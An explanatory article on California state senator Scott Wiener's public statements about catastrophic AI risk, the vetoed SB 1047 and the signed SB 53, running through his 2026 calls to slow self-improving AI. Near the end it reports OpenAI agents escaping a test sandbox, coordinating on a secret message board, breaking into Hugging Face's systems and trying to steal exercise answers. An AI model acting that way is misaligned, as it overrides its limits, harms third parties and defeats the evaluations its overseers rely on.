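# Scott Wiener's public statements on catastrophic AI risk and light-touch regulation

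## Who is Scott Wiener, and which AI bills was he speaking for?

Scott Wiener is a Democratic politician from San Francisco who, as a member of the California State Senate, wrote two bills on the dangers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Wiener has defended both in press releases, podcasts, open letters and posts on X. It matters which bill he was discussing, because SB 1047 would have made developers accountable for preventing disasters, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish what they are doing about the risk.

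Wiener trained as a lawyer, worked as a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, joined the city's Board of Supervisors in 2011 and moved to the state Senate in December 2016. He is probably best known in California for laws meant to increase housing construction. In November 2026 he won the US House seat that former Speaker Nancy Pelosi is giving up. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, as CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He takes office on January 3, 2027.

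On many questions he sides with the technology industry. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office cited his legislation speeding up permits for semiconductor plants. All of his AI bills included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give startups and academics cheap access to the hardware that AI research needs. He has been less supportive of telecom companies, and wrote California's 2018 net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest.

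### How he came to the subject

In October 2025, a few weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener described the origins of the first bill at length on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast hosted by two legal scholars for the legal affairs site Lawfare (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that people he trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, had asked him to talk about AI safety. During 2023 he went to a series of dinners and salons where researchers described what they were building and what worried them about it. They complained that the public's only protection was a set of "non-binding pledges" by the companies, and they were interested in a policy that would go further. The first bill grew out of those conversations.

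This account calls for some caution because it is a politician's recollection, two years later, of how he came to listen to his constituents. The record does support parts of it. In the press release for his first AI proposal, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office named the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, as one of the groups it had consulted. There was also worry inside the AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies who listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

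It is harder to tell whether sceptics of these risks got the same hearing. Critics later accused Wiener of drafting SB 1047 with one side of the debate, which he calls "conspiracy-brain". He says he texted the public outline to venture capitalists and senior technology people he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. He says he later sent a draft of the bill to several people who ended up opposing it, and that some of them first told him it looked reasonable. He would not name them, so nobody can check that part. The outline was in print about five months before SB 1047, which counts in his favour.

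### The bills in order

| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes the SB 294 outline | – |
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | – |
| May 21, 2024 | Senate passes SB 1047 | 32–1 |
| August 28, 2024 | Assembly passes an amended SB 1047 | 48–16 |
| August 29, 2024 | Senate accepts the amendments | 30–9 |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | – |
| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | – |
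| May 28, 2025 | Senate passes SB 53 | 37–0 |
| June 17, 2025 | Newsom's working group publishes its final report | – |
| July 8, 2025 | Wiener adds the transparency duties to SB 53 | – |
| September 12, 2025 | Assembly passes SB 53 | 59–7 |
| September 13, 2025 | Senate accepts the amendments | 29–8 |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | – |

A press release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the Senate's last vote on SB 1047 as 29–9, one short of the official count. The unanimous Senate vote on SB 53 is less impressive than it looks, because it took place six weeks before Wiener added the parts that companies would argue about, according to LegiScan's copy of the legislature's records, *CA SB53* (2025).

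**SB 294** was an intent bill, an outline that a legislator publishes to collect reactions when it is too late in the year for the normal process. The bill number is older than the AI text. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB294* has a first draft dated February 2, 2023, seven months before Wiener unveiled the outline. Under the outline, frontier companies would have to test their models for safety risks and give the state their plans for responding to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess those plans and carry out audits. Companies that failed to take precautions would face "strong liability", and cloud providers would have to know which customers were renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. The requirements would apply based on the amount of computing power used in training, but the outline did not yet set a threshold.

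Wiener says the outline was largely consistent with what became SB 1047, and on testing, liability, cloud customers and CalCompute that is fair.

**SB 1047** was the full bill. In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that champion it are its sponsors. The February 2024 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, names three:

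- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco AI safety group;
- Encode Justice, a youth organisation;
- Economic Security California, a progressive economic policy group.

The opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and the Democratic members of Congress Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna.

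### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for danger and under what conditions it would order a shutdown.

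A "full shutdown" meant halting the training, the model, and every modified version of it, but only where the developer controlled them. Developers of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, would therefore not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener told his hosts that he had changed the shutdown requirement after open-source developers complained.

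The text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, sets out more duties that applied before release. The bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", its term for disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon. The developer also had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. The state's Attorney General could sue violators.

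The bill changed a good deal between drafts. Wiener recalls about three months of near silence after he introduced it, until some large accounts on X that favour the fastest possible AI development "had a meltdown about it". CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) includes the successive drafts. In the last round of changes, developers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and could instead send a signed statement to the Attorney General. The ban on release now applied where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "will" cause critical harm, rather than that it "can". But the last round also tightened one requirement, bringing the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

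### What the threshold measured

SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that amount of computing cost more than $100 million.

An operation here is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model means doing an enormous number of these steps while adjusting the model's weights, and 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is the total over the whole of training. It is an amount, like kilometres driven, and should not be confused with a computer's speed. The bill's rules for cloud providers help to picture the size. They applied to clusters of machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would reach the line in

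10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

and in practice it would take longer, since real training never runs at the theoretical maximum.

The $100 million covered only the cost of computing, as reasonably assessed by the developer using average market prices for cloud computing when training began. It excluded salaries and data. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. If the price fell to fifty cents, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, which would then apply only above 2 × 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore rise as computing got cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could reset the number of operations, but the dollar figure was fixed in the text apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

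Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, had a separate, lower threshold. A company became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune an existing covered model.

These numbers measure what went into a model rather than what it can do, on the assumption that more computing produces more capable models, and that more capable models can do more damage. A developer can work out both figures before training starts, when there is no model to test. But a small model might be dangerous too, a point Newsom raised in his veto message. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office said that a model over the threshold would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today", which would mean the bill covered no existing model.

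### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. According to Wiener, two of the three had opposed SB 1047 and one was more sympathetic. Their final report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and others can check them. It did not endorse any particular bill.

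Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of the old bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and said he would consider adding more once the report was out. The July amendments added more provisions. Further changes in the Assembly then narrowed the bill by removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

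The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the one for training cost. It places its heaviest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may not punish certain safety employees who report serious dangers.

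Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 is a transparency law.

### Where his views are on record

Press releases are the most plentiful source and the most heavily scripted. They are good evidence of what Wiener wanted the public to think of a bill on a given day. One example is his August 2024 description of SB 1047 as a "light touch, commonsense measure", the accuracy of which is disputed. His open letters are just as carefully drafted, but they contain more argument because he has to answer particular objections. His speeches are usually prepared too. He speaks freely in edited interviews, though an editor chose which answers to keep and may have cut his qualifications.

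Some of Wiener's posts on X are quick replies during arguments. Others read like press releases, such as the one after his election in which he said he was "humbled to carry forward the powerful legacy of this seat". The Jerusalem Post quoted that post in *Scott Wiener to take over Nancy Pelosi's House seat*.

Transcripts of long podcasts come closest to showing how Wiener speaks without a script. On *Scaling Laws*, he asks whether he is allowed to swear, then calls X a "shitshow platform". He also calls *Zauderer*, a 1980s Supreme Court decision on when government can force companies to disclose facts, a "terrible decision". A minute later, after Rozenshtein points out that the decision was meant to give regulators more room, Wiener takes that back and blames the rulings that came after it.

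He is also less exact about his own bill when he talks freely. He told the hosts that frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must disclose a summary of their safety policy. According to the committee's analysis, they only have to disclose a few basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. He also agreed that a company could comply by admitting that it has no safety policy, but under the analysis, large developers must write one and follow it. The transcript was produced by software and contains its own errors, such as "account compute" for CalCompute. The bill text and the committee's analysis are safer guides to what the law requires than his recollection.

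## What dangers does he describe, and why does he reject the name "doomer"?

In 2024 Wiener warned about weapons of mass destruction built with an AI's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and serious crimes committed by AI systems running with little supervision. SB 1047 classed all of these as "critical harm". Wiener paraphrased the bill's definition fairly closely on a Lawfare podcast, transcribed in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024).

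| Critical harm in SB 1047 | Wiener's version, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, causing mass casualties | A "chemical, nuclear, biological, et cetera weapon" |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | "Cyber crime", or damage to critical infrastructure, above $500 million |
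| An AI acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a serious crime for a person, causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Not mentioned separately |
| Other grave harms of comparable severity | "Harms of a similar scale" |

He may have meant the third row by "cyber crime", but the transcript is garbled at that point. He also leaves out the casualties. A chemical weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties, regardless of the financial damage, while the cyberattacks and crimes could count by causing either mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm. The definition did not apply if a chatbot gave someone a poison recipe that any ordinary person could find on public websites.

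This is a narrow list. Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted the bill with other state efforts on AI, which dealt with misinformation, abuse and discrimination. In a letter quoted in a Los Angeles Times (2024) editorial, eight members of Congress from California objected to a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and asked for laws on present harms such as election deepfakes and revenge porn. Wiener answered on the podcast that California should do both, and that some of the people telling him to regulate how AI is used were also fighting the bills that did so. That is a fair reply about priorities, but it doesn't address the objection that the risks are hypothetical.

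### The p(doom) question

In his last question, Frazier asked Wiener for his p(doom), AI slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its power.

Wiener first cited other people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but gave none of his own. He thought Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had said 15%, which he called "still concerning", and he mentioned others who say 40% or 1%. He said he was not focused on doomsday and added, "I'm not a doomer." "Doomer" is a usually dismissive name for someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely.

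He then gave a different example, shutting down the power grid, which he said would not be doomsday but would be a "very tangible, significant harm that we can all envision". He contrasted it with robots taking over and rounding everyone up. He said that criminals already try to shut down grids and banking systems, and that he was focused on those kinds of harm. Frazier then ended the interview without asking a follow-up question.

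Wiener declined to estimate the chance of extinction, but he never said it was small, and he found someone else's estimate of 15% worrying. A person who puts the risk at 5% is not a doomer in the usual sense but might still be very worried about it, so Wiener can reject the name and still consider the risk serious.

The power grid is a good example for a politician because everyone has been through a blackout, but it is weaker as an argument for this bill. Most attacks on infrastructure cause far less than $500 million in damage, so criminals' attempts today do not show that AI will make attacks of that size more likely. Wiener's case for the bill depends on AI making them more likely, which he mostly assumed on the podcast.

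### Wanting safety tests without expecting extinction

A few weeks earlier, Piper (2024), a writer at the news site Vox, had questioned Wiener about each of the critics' objections. He told her he was "not a doomer in any respect" and was excited about AI, citing the prospect of a cure for cancer, effective treatments for a broad range of viruses, and clean energy breakthroughs that nobody had imagined. He also said that every powerful technology brings risk and that the bill was not meant to eliminate it. "Life is about risk," he said. He repeated this line to Frazier, adding that trying to remove all risk can itself do damage by holding back innovation.

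His overall argument is roughly as follows. A technology powerful enough to cure cancer is probably powerful enough to do great harm. If the harm is big enough, even a small chance of it justifies a precaution that imposes little burden. The large AI companies say they already test their models for such dangers, so requiring the tests should add little to their work. The argument does not rely on a risk of human extinction.

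Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing damage at the bill's minimum of $500 million. The expected loss is

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million,

and tests and safeguards that halve the chance are worth $2.5 million, before counting any deaths. Wiener does not do this sum himself, and a sceptic can reject it by saying that the true chance is one in a million, or that the tests do not work.

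Wiener deferred to others on whether safety tests work. When Frazier asked how a developer could show that a foreign criminal would not misuse an open model, Wiener said "I'm not a technologist" and pointed out that Meta, which makes such models, says it tests them. He took the companies' word that testing is possible, but not that they would keep doing it. In a statement his office released after Newsom's veto, he said that voluntary commitments from industry "rarely work out well for the public".

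He also accused his opponents of contradicting themselves. He told Piper that they would call the dangers "all science fiction" and then say they could not possibly accept liability if the catastrophes happened.

Wiener caught a real inconsistency in anyone who held both views in that strong form. But many opponents objected instead that the bill made developers answer for what their users might do, a complaint the Los Angeles Times editorial also described. Someone could think that unfair whether or not disaster is likely. A company could also think catastrophe very improbable and still worry about the cost of audits and paperwork, or about a court deciding years later that its precautions were unreasonable.

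### The critics' case about motives

Many opponents thought Wiener's own views were irrelevant because of who was behind the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism (EA). That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have concluded that preventing human extinction should be among the highest priorities. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters by writing, "EA just doing EA things." The newsletter From the New World said the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors".

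The bill's supporters sometimes described it in much the same way. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to SB 1047, summed it up as forcing companies to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". Many of the people who worked for the bill were worried about extinction.

But they do not seem to have recruited Wiener. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, told the careers and research group 80,000 Hours that Wiener had become interested on his own and had published his outline before he sought organisations to help turn it into a full bill. Calvin was not neutral, but his account agrees with Wiener's. He also compared the harms the bill covered to the categories of risk in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which suggests that the sponsors were not alone in worrying about them.

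Wiener complained to Piper that opponents treated anyone focused on safety as a member of a cult. He told her that SB 1047 only required understanding the risk and reducing it where possible, and that he thought "the vast majority of people" would support that. Piper had cited a poll in which 77% of Californians favoured the bill. This supports his claim, although we can't tell from the figure what those people were afraid of.

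The bill could be a good idea whatever the motives behind it, since a rule that prevents a $500 million cyberattack also helps people who think human extinction from AI is nonsense. Critics have a better case when they point to the bill's text, because Wiener's favourite example, criminals attacking the grid, covered only part of it. SB 1047 also counted serious crimes by an AI acting with limited human oversight among the harms it aimed to prevent, and it required developers to build in a way to shut their models down. Those provisions suit someone who worries about losing control of an AI at least as well as someone who worries about criminals.

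### From criminals to self-improving AI

Scott Wiener's list of catastrophes hardly changed for a while. *AI That Benefits Everyone*, his campaign's platform for the 2026 congressional race, listed mass casualty events, attacks on critical infrastructure, and biological or chemical weapons. It also promised to spread AI's benefits and discussed more ordinary harms, including job losses, deepfakes and government surveillance. It did not mention AI that improves itself. The platform dates from about May 2026, when Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, interviewed him about his plans for technology.

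In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The employees saw a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

Wiener's language changed on September 4, 2026, when he and four other state legislators wrote an open letter. They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got around safeguards, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, the legislators called these events a "warning shot". They wrote that much of the digital infrastructure society runs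 on was at risk if researchers could not stop their models from "going rogue".

The target is still the systems everyone depends on, as in 2024, but the attacker is now the model instead of the criminal he described on the podcast.

In November he went further, in an interview he gave MIT Technology Review hours after news outlets declared him the winner of his election. According to Newsroom America's summary, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he talked repeatedly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better still. He said "We need to slow this down" and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster". He had been alarmed by a report from the day before, which he called "very concerning".

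### What METR found

The report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The same day, AP (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks looking at performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace in one year, and AI is responsible for about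 0.8 of the extra year.

The uncertainty is large. The pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. On that last figure, AI would account for only about a third of a year's extra progress (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

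Self-improvement is recursive in the frightening sense only if each improvement makes the next one come faster, so that a company goes from two times its old pace to four times and then to eight. A company that stays at two times is moving quickly but not speeding up. METR measured a speed-up and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it growing over the next year, but this doesn't show that the speed-up will compound.

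Cotra (2026) takes the possibility very seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the report. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of pace that AI can plausibly explain. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

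Salvaggio (2026) is much less impressed. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, he calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. An AI company has commercial reasons to let investors think its product is about to improve rapidly. This is a reason to be cautious about the redacted evidence, but it does not explain away the speed-up that METR measured.

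### Has he contradicted himself?

On December 3, Wiener told an Axios event in San Francisco that self-improving AI is "the definition of loss of control". According to Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, he also said "We are running out of time" and that there wasn't a year or two to figure things out. He wanted to block self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, if ever.

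Taken literally, his definition is wrong. People lose control of an AI when they can no longer correct or stop it. Engineers who use Claude to speed up their research, and can still switch it off, have not lost control yet. The employees were more careful in their July statement, where they described loss of control as something that acceleration might lead to.

Wiener has arguably reversed himself. In 2024 he dismissed the idea of machines taking over and told people to think about the power grid. Two years later, his main worry is AI that humans cannot control, which is much closer to what he dismissed. The idea of uncontrollable AI was not new. Salvaggio traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines designing ever better machines. A suspicious reader could conclude that Wiener always had this fear and kept quiet about it while he needed votes for SB 1047.

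The other reading is that he applied his 2024 test, whether a harm was tangible and already happening, to new facts. By September 2026 AI agents were breaking into a real company's systems, and by November AI research had measurably sped up. The timing supports this reading, because each change in his language came soon after a public event, and the platform he ran on in the spring had none of the new language. He also never claimed in 2024 that AI could not escape control. SB 1047 already covered harm caused by AI acting with little oversight, and SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks.

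The second reading fits the record better, but we can't rule out the first because we can't know what he privately believed in 2024. Neither Lotz nor Newsroom America reports him giving a probability of extinction or accepting the name "doomer". His attitude to risk has clearly changed. He used to say that the aim was to reduce risk and that eliminating it would do harm. A block that might never be lifted comes close to trying to eliminate a risk. That is consistent with his older view only if self-improving AI is a special case, where a mistake could be impossible to undo. He may well think so, but he does not make that argument in the reported remarks.

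## Why did he call SB 1047 "light-touch", and does the description hold?

Wiener called SB 1047 light-touch mainly because it left out three measures he had rejected: a state licence before a company could release a frontier model, automatic liability for any damage a model caused, and a right for any member of the public to sue. He listed these in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published in May 2024. He used the phrase again that July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), an open letter to two investors campaigning against the bill (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz). In August he repeated it at a news conference covered by Fortune (2024).

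He has also described the bill as serious and impactful but "not hardcore", which is probably fairer than "light-touch". SB 1047 was mild compared with licensing, but it required much more of AI developers than American law usually requires of software developers.

### Tests without a licence

Under SB 1047, a company would have run its own tests, decided whether its model was safe enough, and released it without the prior permission that a licence requires. At a town hall in May 2024, Wiener said he did not want "the government involved in deciding what models can and can't be training", according to *Wiener*, Transformer's newsletter report on the event.

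The Attorney General could still have asked a judge to enforce the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Wiener wrote in May that the state would have to prove an imminent threat to public safety, which he called "a very high bar".

He also argued that the tests were nothing new. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had promised the White House they would test their models for dangers before release, and a larger group made further safety promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wiener told the two investors that a law would hold companies to their promises when their leadership changed or competition got fiercer.

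Semafor asked Wiener in February 2024 why the bill was needed if companies were already being careful. He answered that nobody knew exactly what the companies were doing, and that people had worried about inadequate safety protocols at one large corporation, which he would not name.

That is a good reason to pass a law, but it weakens the claim that the law would change little. The burden would have been light only for companies that were already careful. Even they would have had to do things they had not promised, such as hiring an independent auditor every year. They would also have had to keep their test results for as long as the model was available plus five years, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

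### Who could sue over a $600 million blackout?

Wiener told the investors that the liability in SB 1047 was "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". Suppose, for example, that a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a frontier model, and criminals use the model to break into a power company's control systems and wreck $600 million worth of equipment.

Under ordinary negligence law, the power company can sue the developer, but it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure helped cause the damage. Under strict liability, the developer pays if the model caused the damage, even if it took every sensible precaution. This is roughly the automatic liability that Wiener rejected.

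| Law | Who could sue the developer | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (existing law) | The power company, and anyone the blackout injured | The developer was careless, and its carelessness helped cause the harm |
| Automatic liability (rejected by Wiener) | The power company, and anyone else the law allowed | The model caused the harm |
| SB 1047 (final text) | Only the Attorney General | The developer broke one of the bill's rules, causing harm or an imminent threat |

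Under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have sought damages, plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. Here that would be

0.10 × $200 million = $20 million,

rising to 30%, or $60 million, for a later violation.

Wiener was right that the bill's liability was narrower than liability under negligence law, which lets any injured person sue the developer of a model of any size. But the bill left negligence law in place, so it would have added to developers' legal risk, though perhaps not by much. The Attorney General could have sued a developer, as could an injured party such as a power company.

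Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that Wiener had exaggerated the existing risk. The firm argued that contracts usually govern the use of software, and that courts then tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. That argument would not help the developer much here, because the power company never signed a contract with the developer and lost physical equipment. The developer would do better to argue that the criminals caused the damage and that it could not have foreseen their actions. Wiener had acknowledged in May that this area of law was "new and unsettled".

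Wiener misdescribed his own bill on one point. He told the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill at the time also let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). In August, at Anthropic's request, Wiener limited such suits to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. The amendment brought the bill close to how he had described it in July.

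### Which critics misread the bill?

Brookings concluded that opponents had misrepresented the bill in several ways, but also that parts of the text were unclear. By then Wiener had rewritten many of the disputed passages, so whether a criticism was fair depends on which draft the critic had read. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, described the last round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

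| Subject | July 2024 draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Lying to the state about safety | Perjury, a crime | Existing civil penalties |
| Who oversees the rules | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with an expert board |
| Fine-tuning a covered model | Covered above a set amount of computing | Also has to cost more than $10 million |
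| Shutdown duty | Unclear for models outside the developer's control | Only models the developer controls |

The easiest claim to dismiss was Y Combinator's suggestion that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Wiener pointed out that perjury requires knowingly lying, so an honest mistake doesn't count. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct", but worried that executives would have to swear to guesses about risks nobody could measure.

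Some critics also said that developers would have to prove their models safe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". That is probably true, but the July draft required only reasonable assurance, which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Andreessen Horowitz had a better complaint, that the draft explained only what the term did not mean. Courts have interpreted reasonable care, the standard that replaced it, for centuries. Brookings thought that the change probably made the bill less rigorous and its legal effects more predictable.

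Wiener was nearly right about startups. In May he wrote, accurately, that the bill would spare the "vast majority" of them, but in July he told the investors that it did not cover startups at all. The July claim was too broad, because a startup with enough money could train a covered model, and Andreessen Horowitz said several of its companies had raised well over $100 million for training.

The firm also objected that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. This was true of the July draft, but at one dollar per 10^18 operations, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would have cost $30 million. The firm was wrong that at least three models had already passed this threshold. It had counted the computing used to train them from scratch, but the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

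### Open models and other people's crimes

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher, objected that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. When the investors made the same complaint, Wiener replied that he had recently made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The June amendment was less clear than he said, because it limited the duty for modified versions and copies but elsewhere still required the full shutdown of "a covered model" with no such limit. Wiener fixed this in August.

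The amendment did not remove every worry about open models. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that releasing a dangerous model's weights was careless in itself. Wiener told the investors that SB 1047 "does nothing to stifle the power of open source", which is too strong, because a developer whose tests had found a serious danger would have had good reason to keep the weights private. That was arguably the right result, but it still restricts open models.

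Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, had the more basic objection that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology itself. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into almost anything. Andreessen Horowitz added that building a biological weapon or launching a large cyberattack was already a crime.

Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, answered this at the May town hall. He said a terrorist group with a powerful model would not care that its plan was illegal, and that for some harms, jailing someone afterward is too late. This is convincing for an attack that could kill thousands of people. Ng's motor comparison also works less well for a company that runs its model on its own servers than for open models, because the company can watch for misuse and cut people off, which a motor maker cannot do.

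In August Wiener clarified that a developer would be responsible only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm. If the attackers in the blackout case could have done the same thing just as easily without the model, the developer would not have been liable under the bill.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message he warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks.

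He had a point about size, since a small model built for biology could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes emails. But Wiener had left out smaller models so that startups and academics would not have to comply, and investors were complaining that he had not exempted enough. Covering small models would have made the bill much less light-touch.

In his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

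### From liability to transparency

The blackout case illustrates Wiener's contrast between a liability law and a transparency law. Under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation, a twentieth of the $20 million possible under SB 1047 in the same case. The state cannot use SB 53 to recover the $600 million, although the power company can still sue for negligence.

Reporters have sometimes exaggerated the contrast between SB 1047 and SB 53. In the introduction to his 2025 interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Maxwell Zeff wrote that SB 1047 would have made companies liable for any harm their models caused. But the bill's safety duties concerned only critical harms, and a company would have met them by taking reasonable care. SB 53 is still certainly weaker. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell,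 2025) reported that tech companies lobbied for changes that weakened it.

Wiener made SB 53 sound even weaker on Lawfare's podcast when he agreed that a company could lawfully declare that it has no safety policy. The law does require large developers to have one, but it lets them choose its contents and sets no minimum level of safety.

### The breach that SB 53 missed

The law got its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. During an internal test, the agents had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, and they were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exercise. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for Mission Local, that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined the attack.

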